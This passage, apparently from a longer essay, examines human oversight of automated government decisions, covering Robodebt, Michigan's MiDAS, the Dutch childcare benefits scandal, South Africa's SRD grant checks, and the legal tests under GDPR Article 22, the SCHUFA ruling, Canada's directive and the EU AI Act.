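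The argument that people catch the machine's errors is stronger. Allegheny County's screeners could hear the call and read the family's records, and they often resisted scores that a glitch had made too low. Petrov knew how unreliable his satellites were. Green mentions the Allegheny study but gives it little weight compared with the many experiments in which people overrode the machine badly.

Some of those experiments may have left out the main thing a reviewer can contribute. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their tools and their professionals the same facts about each applicant. This made the comparison fair, but it meant nobody could ring a referee or ask an applicant about a gap in employment. In interviews, the professionals said their value lay in judging a person's particular situation, a claim the experiment didn't test.

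Marta has claimed a rent allowance, and the income figure her caseworker sees includes an estimate for one month. If the caseworker has nothing else to go on, they can only accept the figure or guess. A payslip for that month would let them correct the figure, even if they don't know how the program works.

But more information doesn't guarantee better decisions. Judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study had information about defendants that the algorithm lacked, yet most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This may be because judges never find out whether the people they jail would have come to court. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study similarly complained that without feedback on their own decisions or the tool's, they could not judge how either had performed.

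Reviewers also cannot see every kind of error in an individual file. A caseworker in Amsterdam could have examined each application carefully without noticing that the model wrongly flagged foreigners more often, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of results. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish the person who can stop a single output from the people who monitor results over weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. An agency that appoints only the caseworker has nobody checking for bias against a group.

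### What makes review work

Human review has worked best where reviewers had their own evidence or were better at the task than the machine. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the research group AlgoSoc explains. These requirements are sensible, but reviewers also need evidence. Without a payslip, even a trained caseworker with full authority to override the machine can't correct Marta's income.

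The order of work matters too. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which people used advice better if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing it. An asylum caseworker could read Samira's transcript, note the main points and only then open the summary. A bribe missing from the summary would then be much easier to spot, though the summary would no longer save much time.

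People and machines may also do better when each handles a separate part of a task than when both make the whole decision and the person picks between the answers. In the 2026 analysis, studies that divided the work showed larger gains over people alone and better results relative to whichever of the two was stronger alone. The analysis cautions that other differences between the studies could explain this. In a benefit office, a program might search for missing payslips while the caseworker alone judges hardship.

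Reviewers also need to see some of the cases that the machine did not flag. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers and on how competent the reviewers are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in US food aid, shows how much these two factors could matter. It assumes that the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors among the flags. Together they fix 64 per cent of the detectable errors (0.8 × 0.8), or 48 per cent if either rate falls to 60 per cent.

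| Assumption | Jurisdictions that reach the error target, flagged cases only | With ordinary review as well |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |

Even a perfect detector did worse in the simulation than a mediocre one combined with ordinary review, because a reviewer who opens only flagged files can't find errors in the others. The rates are assumptions, so the table doesn't show what a real agency would achieve.

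An agency could test its reviewers before the tool goes live by slipping files with known errors into their work. If they catch 30 out of 50, the detection rate is 60 per cent. The agency would also have to count the correct outputs they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Green found no policy that required agencies to test how well people and an algorithm worked together before using it.

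## How wrongful decisions came to light and were stopped

Agencies rarely tested whether their staff could catch a system's mistakes, so most mistakes came to light when claimants appealed or when lawyers, journalists and judges looked into the cases. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal each continued after a lawyer working for the government had objected.

| | Australia | Michigan | Netherlands |
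|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2015 (pilot) | October 2013 | 2013 (risk model) |
| First credible internal warning | Late 2014 | Date unclear | March 2017 |
| Stop | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 (full repayment for small mistakes) |
| People affected | About 433,000 | 43,928 fraud findings reversed | Nearly 70,000 registered as possible victims |
| Money repaid | A$751 million in debts, plus A$112 million and up to A$475 million in compensation | US$20.8 million in refunds, plus a US$20 million settlement | Budget approaching €12 billion |

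### An inquiry that kept Robodebt going

Government lawyers doubted that averaging was legal months before the pilot, which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates to April 2015. In early 2016 compliance officers told their managers, in person and in writing, that the scheme was going wrong. The managers dismissed these complaints, according to the public policy scholar Don Moynihan in *Robodebt: When automation fails*. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, asked the government to suspend the scheme.

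The department paused its online system in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at that point. But the ombudsman reported in April that the system complied with law and policy, and the department resumed using it.

The ombudsman had relied on what officials chose to disclose. According to the royal commission's findings, as set out by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January. Her department later handed it over with new advice that supported averaging, and said the scheme had changed in between. The scheme had not changed, and the lawyer had written the new advice under pressure. The anti-corruption commission found against Wilson but did not refer her to prosecutors,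 because key admissions made to its inquiry cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

People could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two levels. The first sat in private, normally without the department, and did not publish its social security decisions, while the second published most of its decisions. According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the first level questioned averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. The department therefore lost the argument in about 79 per cent of these cases.

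Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department had left two of his legal questions unanswered and sent nobody to the hearing, despite his invitation. Its lawyers then concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department carried on averaging because some other tribunal members still accepted it.

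The department never appealed against any of the adverse rulings. Each time, it gave up the debt in question and kept using the method. An appeal would have taken the issue to the second level, where the public could read the result. In May 2018 somebody in the department recommended against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The royal commission found that nobody had told the head of the department about the rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key ruling from 2017 (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

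Losing at the tribunal affected few of the department's debts because so few people appealed. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculates that about one wrongful debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. He counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, whereas the Federal Court counted 433,000 people. The 431 decisions against the department amount to roughly one for every 1,800 debts in his count.

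Deanna Amato sued in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. A judgment against the government there would have been public and binding. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of income averaging broke social security law. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone and conceded Amato's case.

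A new tribunal has since replaced the old one. It must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, it can compel an agency to attend, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal when he gave his speech, thinks a body with these powers and duties would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

Carney is less confident, and the early record supports him. The new tribunal reported its first systemic problem, income apportionment, in December 2024. The department had already paused recovery of the debts, and the council responsible for investigating such problems declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal also failed to detect that a separate system had been unlawfully cancelling jobseekers' payments since 2022. Publishing decisions and reporting problems can help only after somebody has appealed, and the reforms do little to increase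 the number of people who appeal.

### Two settlements and a royal commission

Robodebt's victims filed a class action in November 2019. Under the first settlement, approved in 2021, the government paid 112 million dollars. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, with legal costs included. It amounts to less than 300 dollars for each of the about 381,000 people who had paid debts.

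The royal commission then made public thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the group, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them to seek an appeal against the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully and caused harm. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to 548.5 million dollars more, with 475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

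Beach (2026), the judge who approved the new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". His predecessor in 2021 had preferred to see it as a "stuff-up". Beach thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were well known. Because the case settled, no court has tried the allegation.

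People who repaid an averaged debt can claim a fixed 1,750 dollars without evidence of harm, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to 50,000 dollars for psychiatric illness. Relatives and others close to someone who died can claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death and the death made them mentally ill. People who received a letter but never an averaged debt get no compensation.

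About 116,000 of the 433,000 people registered, little more than a quarter. One objector had warned that many vulnerable people would not realise they had to register. The government sent the notices by post, email, text message and its online inbox, so it may have missed some of the people who never saw their original Robodebt letters. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed payments, so someone who received a wrongful debt in 2016 may wait 12 years.

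### Michigan stopped sooner but compensated few

Michigan issued automatic fraud findings for 22 months. Many appeals had accumulated by 2015, but the director stopped the automatic findings that August because of a warning from her own staff. The federal official's letter came a month later, so it cannot have prompted her decision, though it would have made the automatic findings harder to resume.

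State auditors had earlier pushed the agency in the opposite direction by warning that it was missing overpayments. They still have reason to look for these, since an audit in December 2023 found more than 245 million dollars in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan. But an agency that hears only about missed fraud has a strong incentive to flag more people. Michigan had no comparable figure for false accusations until it reviewed its own findings.

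Claimants sued in 2015, and the case went to Michigan's supreme court twice. In 2019 the court limited the case to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the state's later settlement announcement. In 2022 it ruled that claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

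About 3,200 people were due to share the money, an average of 6,250 dollars each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost. But there were only about 7 per cent as many recipients as reversed findings. Others could get a refund of what the agency had taken, but the settlement gave them nothing for lost homes or ruined credit.

### How the Dutch scandal came out

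Dutch parents appealed, but for years judges sided with the tax authorities. The country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment even after a small mistake, and changed its interpretation only in October 2019. Publishing the decisions, as Australia now does, would not have helped these parents.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents whose benefits the Dutch authorities had stopped in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authorities, advised her superiors that these parents had been treated wrongly and deserved compensation. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman criticised the same case that August. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then spent years extracting documents from the government. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee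 reported an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the next month.

Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for compensation. Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases by the end of 2025, according to a letter to parliament in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026). Parents can also claim for further damage through a government website or a foundation called SGH. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose SGH, although an offer takes about three months there and can take one month through the website. Parents whom the tax authorities treated as fraudsters may have good reason to avoid a government website.

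In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month. At that rate it would finish about 4,500 by the government's deadline of the end of 2027, but it needs to finish about 10,000, which would take at least 675 a month. Thousands of objections are also outstanding, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The bill may grow because a court ruling makes the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in December 2026 (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

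Compensation has also gone to parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, whose sources had worked closely on the assessments. They said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them 30,000 euros or more, at least 600 million euros in total. They also said that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the mistakes had delayed help for real victims. The estimate comes from insiders, so it is less firm than an audit. If they are right, the ministry ignored its own staff again while repairing the damage from the first time.

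### Why warnings did not travel

In Australia, the government budgeted for the scheme's savings before anybody knew whether it worked. It extended the scheme to five more financial years in two later budget updates, although nobody had properly evaluated the pilots, according to the royal commission's report in Tasmanian Times. An official who questioned averaging was therefore also questioning savings that ministers had already promised. Moynihan writes that officials measured success by gross savings, so a wrongful debt counted as a success until somebody overturned it.

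Many victims did not complain because they assumed they were at fault or could not tell what they had supposedly done wrong. Moynihan describes a screen on which clicking "Next" meant accepting the debt, and many people clicked without reading to the end. Not responding also counted as acceptance. A minister, Alan Tudge, said on television that people who owed money might end up in prison. The royal commission found that he later abused his power by using information about individual recipients to discourage criticism in the press.

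Nobody had an error rate to check the savings figures against. Staff could have estimated the share of debts that were wrong to within about five percentage points by comparing 400 randomly chosen debts with payslips. This would have taken the old compliance team about a week, plus the time employers took to reply. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department document the assumptions behind its savings forecasts and that an outside body audit automated decisions. Both would help, but an auditor who checks only the code might not discover how many debts are wrong.

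### Whether automation was to blame

There is a strong case that Robodebt was a political failure. Ministers wanted savings and spoke of welfare cheats, officials hid the legal problem, and staff had made the same error by hand in the 2015 version. Carney thinks it is "a stretch" even to call the scheme automated decision-making, because it did little more than remove people from an existing process.

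The government could promise the savings only by removing people from the reviews. The plan required 866,857 reviews. At 20,000 a year, the old compliance team would have needed 43 years to finish them, so no minister could have put the savings in a five-year budget. Automation also made errors accumulate faster than tribunals could correct them.

Software can also make a government less willing to correct a policy, because changing a system is harder than sending caseworkers a memo with new instructions. Carney describes how Britain's government refused to change Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age, after adverse findings about how it treated irregular pay. Officials successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

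Automation explains less about the wrongful decisions in the Netherlands than about those in Michigan. Without the risk model, the Dutch tax authorities could still have investigated every applicant with Ghanaian nationality, and would still have demanded full repayment over a missing signature. Staff in Michigan also relied on averaged wages, but when the program worked alone, nobody had to look at a claim before a penalty was imposed.

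## What the law lets officials hand to a machine

The Robodebt debts were unlawful because an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight, and they would also have been unlawful if a clerk had calculated them by hand. Most of the law that binds officials applies whether a person or a machine does the work. A smaller group of rules applies only when a machine is involved. Some of these depend on whether a person formally took the decision, and others on how much the machine influenced it, so a tool can satisfy one rule and break another.

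### Powers that an official must exercise in person

When a legislature gives a power to a named official, courts in Britain, Australia and many other countries presume that the official must use it personally, because legislators chose that office and can call its holder to account. The presumption can't be absolute, since no tax commissioner can read every file. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), for example, Parliament had given the commissioner the power to waive interest on unpaid tax, the commissioner had delegated it to a deputy, and an officer in Hobart exercised it in the deputy's name.

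A computer program holds no office, so an official can't simply delegate a decision to it as they would to another official. A government can treat the program as a tool, like a calculator, or pass a law under which its output counts as an official's decision. Australia has passed such laws for business names and social security. Its social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, so the rule against delegation was no obstacle to Robodebt. The rule matters more where no such law exists, for example if Diella began awarding tenders that a statute requires an official to award.

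Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about 1.16 million dollars, including about 335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 a tax officer in Hobart typed some details into a template. The computer produced a letter saying the office agreed to accept 839,115 dollars, "inclusive of" estimated interest, and the officer sent it without reading it. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed most of the interest.

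Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They agreed that the letter read like a waiver, but held that a decision to waive interest requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed that a waiver of that size was beyond an officer's authority, so in their view no decision had been made. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that this view of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Kerr would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal work and whether outsiders would take it for a decision. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

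The majority did consider what the officer had actually thought, but their ruling protected an agency from being bound by its own computer's output. Their test could do more harm elsewhere. Australia's main statute on judicial review lets people challenge "decisions", so an agency whose program refused a claim without any human thought might argue that there was nothing to challenge. That argument fails where a law treats the output as a decision, and the majority were interpreting only one tax provision. They also expected such cases to be rare, which Kerr doubted. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether the traditional doctrines still suit automated government, and *Deliberation and automation* argues for a more flexible reading of "decision". Kerr's test seems better to me, because someone who receives a letter can read it but can't know what the sender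 was thinking.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Of the three exceptions, governments mostly need the one for decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests. The other two cover decisions that the person consents to or that a contract requires.

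If Article 22 had applied in Michigan and Australia, it would have covered the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone and the Robodebt debts that followed automatically when nobody replied. But it might not have stopped either scheme, because each government could have passed a law authorising such decisions with some safeguards. The information rights that go with Article 22 would probably have helped more. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Robodebt notices did not explain the averaging.

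The word "solely" gives agencies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. In one German case, that person worked for a different organisation. SCHUFA, a private company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman known in court as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) recounts that the German court saw a gap, because SCHUFA did not have to explain the score if, on its own account, it decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it without the details.

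The CJEU, the EU's highest court, had never interpreted Article 22 before, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the ruling prohibits such scoring in principle, and that the German court had to check whether national law contained a valid exception.

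Under the ruling, how a person acts on a tool's output matters more than whether a person is involved. ICE officers almost never overrode their tool's recommendations to detain, so a European court could well find that such a tool makes the decision. Judges in Dane County departed from the bail recommendation in about a quarter of cases, so the recommendation there looks more like advice. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both calculates the score and acts on it, because the gap in legal protection that worried the court arose when these steps were split between two organisations.

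A test based on behaviour has its own problems. Officials who follow a score after checking it may have the same record as officials who never check. The test is also most likely to catch the most accurate tools, because officials have good reason to follow them. And an agency could weaken the case against it by having staff reject a few outputs a week. I still think the court chose the lesser evil. Using a tool that officials nearly always follow amounts to making policy, and under Article 22 a government that wants to keep such a tool has to get a law passed, so elected politicians at least have to consider it.

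### Courts that judged the whole system

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked records from different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). A SyRI report did not itself stop anyone's payments, because officials still had to investigate. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, so it did not need to decide whether a report counted as an automated decision.

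A government may interfere with private life only if it strikes a fair balance between the intrusion and its purpose. The court held that the SyRI law failed this test and that the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", according to its summary on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. The state had not disclosed the risk model, so neither the judges nor the people it scored could check how it worked. The law lost its binding effect. The judgment is final because the government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

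The Dutch childcare model would probably have failed the same test, because neither parents nor the officials who reviewed them could find out why a parent had scored high. Transparency lets people find errors but does not prevent them. Ofqual's formula might have passed because Ofqual published it, although it was often wrong about individual pupils.

South Africa's High Court went further and looked at who lost out when a computer screened applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with almost no income, and it is now worth 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month. People have to apply online. A computer then checks for their names in tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population databases, and obtains from their bank the total amount they received that month. If the total is above 624 rand, the system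 rejects them. Where the bank and the databases disagree, the system uses the bank's figure.

Suppose Sipho has no income and his sister lends him 700 rand for a bus to a job interview. The check of his bank account counts the loan as income, and he loses his SRD grant for that month. He can appeal, but the regulations forbid him to submit evidence that was not in his application, and the application form had no place for his sister's explanation. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the claimants' figures that 33 per cent of database checks wrongly exclude people and that 99 per cent of appeals fail. If both figures are right, the failure rate of appeals doesn't show that the first decisions were sound, because the appeal relies on the same data.

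In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa declared both checks unconstitutional. The parties accepted that the databases were out of date, and Judge Leonard Twala thought it absurd to expect applicants to correct the government's own records. The judgment cites a 2021 research estimate that the system was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The court also ordered the government to accept applications in person and new evidence on appeal, and ruled that income means money a person receives regularly, so Sipho's loan would not count.

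Twala concluded that the checks served to keep the number of recipients down. The National Treasury denied this, calling the bank check an invaluable reform and warning that without it the government would end up paying people who did not need the money. The figures do not settle the argument. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new regulations arrived in April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) links the fall to the digital process, but the same regulations also cut the income limit from 595 rand to 350. Its author, Mark Gaffley, works for an organisation that is a friend of the court in the appeal (an outsider whom the judges allow to make arguments), according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026).

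The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it said expanding the grant would cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and a judge doubted that applicants too poor to own a phone should be limited to an online form (Damons (2026), in *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled three months later, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026).

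If Twala's reasoning is upheld, it will be the most demanding of these tests, because adding a caseworker to approve each rejection would not satisfy it. But the reasoning rests on a constitutional right to social assistance that many countries don't have. The government must also still find out who is poor, and the judgment strikes down both of its methods without specifying how accurate a replacement must be.

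### What British officials must find out

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22, which had banned most solely automated decisions with serious effects. The new version mostly allows them, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, also gives people the right to be told about such a decision, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

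These protections do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if a machine shaped the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes this gap. The Home Office's asylum summaries fall almost exactly within it. A caseworker decides Samira's claim, so Article 22C does not entitle her to learn that a language model left the bribe out of its summary.

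Huq would fill the gap with a much older rule, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer the question they must legally decide. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary ordered it to abandon them, partly because teachers were threatening not to help with the selection. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister, who had never found out whether the council could manage without the teachers. Huq argues that when a machine materially influences a decision, the information officials need includes whether the machine is suitable and reliable.

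The Court of Appeal has already taken a similar step under equality law. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), it held that the police had not done enough to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The police pointed out that an officer checked every match, but the court did not think that was enough.

The duty to inquire leaves authorities largely free to decide how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Paul Craig, a legal scholar whom Huq cites, doubts that this standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more heavily officials rely on a tool, the more they need to know about it.

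The Home Office could say that it ran a pilot and that caseworkers read the full transcript. That answer became less convincing after so many later summaries failed the department's own checks. Samira's bigger problem is that nobody tells her about the summary, so she can't ask a court to examine the tool that produced it.

### Rules that apply before a system is used

All of these cases began after the harm was done, but Canada tries to sort systems beforehand. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which has bound federal departments since 2020, requires a department to answer a questionnaire about a planned system and publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels.

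| Level | Likely effect on people | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone |
| 2 | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
| 3 | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| 4 | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Other duties, such as outside review and explanations, increase with the level. The directive covers tools that only support a decision, so a department can't avoid it by having a caseworker make the final decision. But departments rate their own systems before anyone knows how those systems will fail. Robodebt's planners could have argued that a debt is reversible because the government can refund the money. The directive is also harder for an affected person to enforce than a statute, because it is an instruction from the government to its own departments.

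Australia has no general law of this kind. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended considering one. Under such a law, agencies would explain their automated decisions in plain language, release their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and provide a clear path to review. In 2026 the federal government moved to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. To be useful, a law would have to let reviewers change the result, which reviewers of Australian care budgets can't do.

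The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in welfare, policing, migration and the courts. Developers must design systems for these uses so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

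These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore probably would not cover Robodebt or MiDAS, although they wrongly accused far more people than Amsterdam's fraud score, which it would cover.

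### Formal presence and real influence

The ban on delegation, the literal wording of Article 22 and Canada's rule about final decisions depend mainly on a person's formal place in the process, while the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22C and the duty to inquire depend more on what the machine and the person each contributed. The table applies the rules to cases from other countries as if they had been in force there.

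| Rule | What matters | Would probably cover | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on delegation | Whether a law lets the program decide | Tenders awarded by a program without legal authority | Robodebt |
| Article 22, read literally | Whether a person took part | MiDAS findings made by the computer alone | MiDAS findings an investigator had approved |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | How strongly people rely on the output | ICE's recommendations to detain | Dane County's bail advice |
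| Article 22C | Whether the person's part was meaningful | Australian care budgets | Asylum summaries |
| Duty to inquire | What officials found out about the tool | ChatGPT's answers about humanities grants | A faulty tool that had passed a plausible test |
| Canada's directive, levels 3 and 4 | Whether a person takes the final decision | Robodebt, if its planners had rated it honestly | Australian care budgets |
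| AI Act | Whether overseers can understand and stop the system | Amsterdam's fraud score | Robodebt |

The Australian care budgets show most clearly the difference between formal and meaningful approval. An official approves each budget, which could satisfy a rule that a person must take the final decision. But that official has no power to move anyone to a different ongoing level, so the approval would be hard to call meaningful.

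"Meaningful" is still vague, and a court will have to decide how much time, evidence and authority it requires. The experiments on human review suggest that authority alone is not enough. A court could ask whether the reviewer saw anything besides the machine's output, which is easier to prove than what the reviewer was thinking.

Article 22 and Article 22C also protect only people, and only where a decision uses data about them. They don't apply to a cancelled contract for hospital equipment, or to a model that estimates what a mining company should pay. The duty to inquire has no such limit, which is a good reason to develop it.

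### The case for letting officials delegate more

All of these rules put the burden of justification on automation. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), object that this subjects human decision-making to too little scrutiny. They describe it as a kind of algorithm too, and a poor one in many respects. Officials forget, get tired and hold prejudices, while committee members fall into groupthink or leave the work to others. Nobody can directly inspect how an official thinks, either. They conclude that an agency should compare a program with the people who would otherwise do the job, and use whichever works better.

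If a program really is more accurate than a person, a right to a human decision may give people a worse decision. The cases of the old Dutch grant office, Amsterdam's biased caseworkers and most of the bail judges in one city all support this argument.

But comparing caseworkers with a program is difficult. Caseworkers' mistakes vary while a program repeats its own, so two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. The comparison also needs an agreed measure of success. An agency can count missed court dates, but people disagree about whether Marta's son's asthma makes a refusal an undue hardship, so the agency can't count correct answers to that question.

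Weizenbaum would add that his objection does not depend on how accurate the machine is. An official who refuses a claim can be asked to defend the refusal and can change their mind. Coglianese and Lai can reply that officials often give reasons that had little to do with their decision, and that many claimants never get to speak to an official.

Coglianese and Lai want agencies to decide case by case whether to automate, to check that the task has a clear goal and enough good data, and to adopt a program only if it demonstrably improves on existing practice. None of the rules in the table requires agencies to demonstrate an improvement. Robodebt would have failed that test, because the department never measured how often the program or the officers it replaced were wrong.
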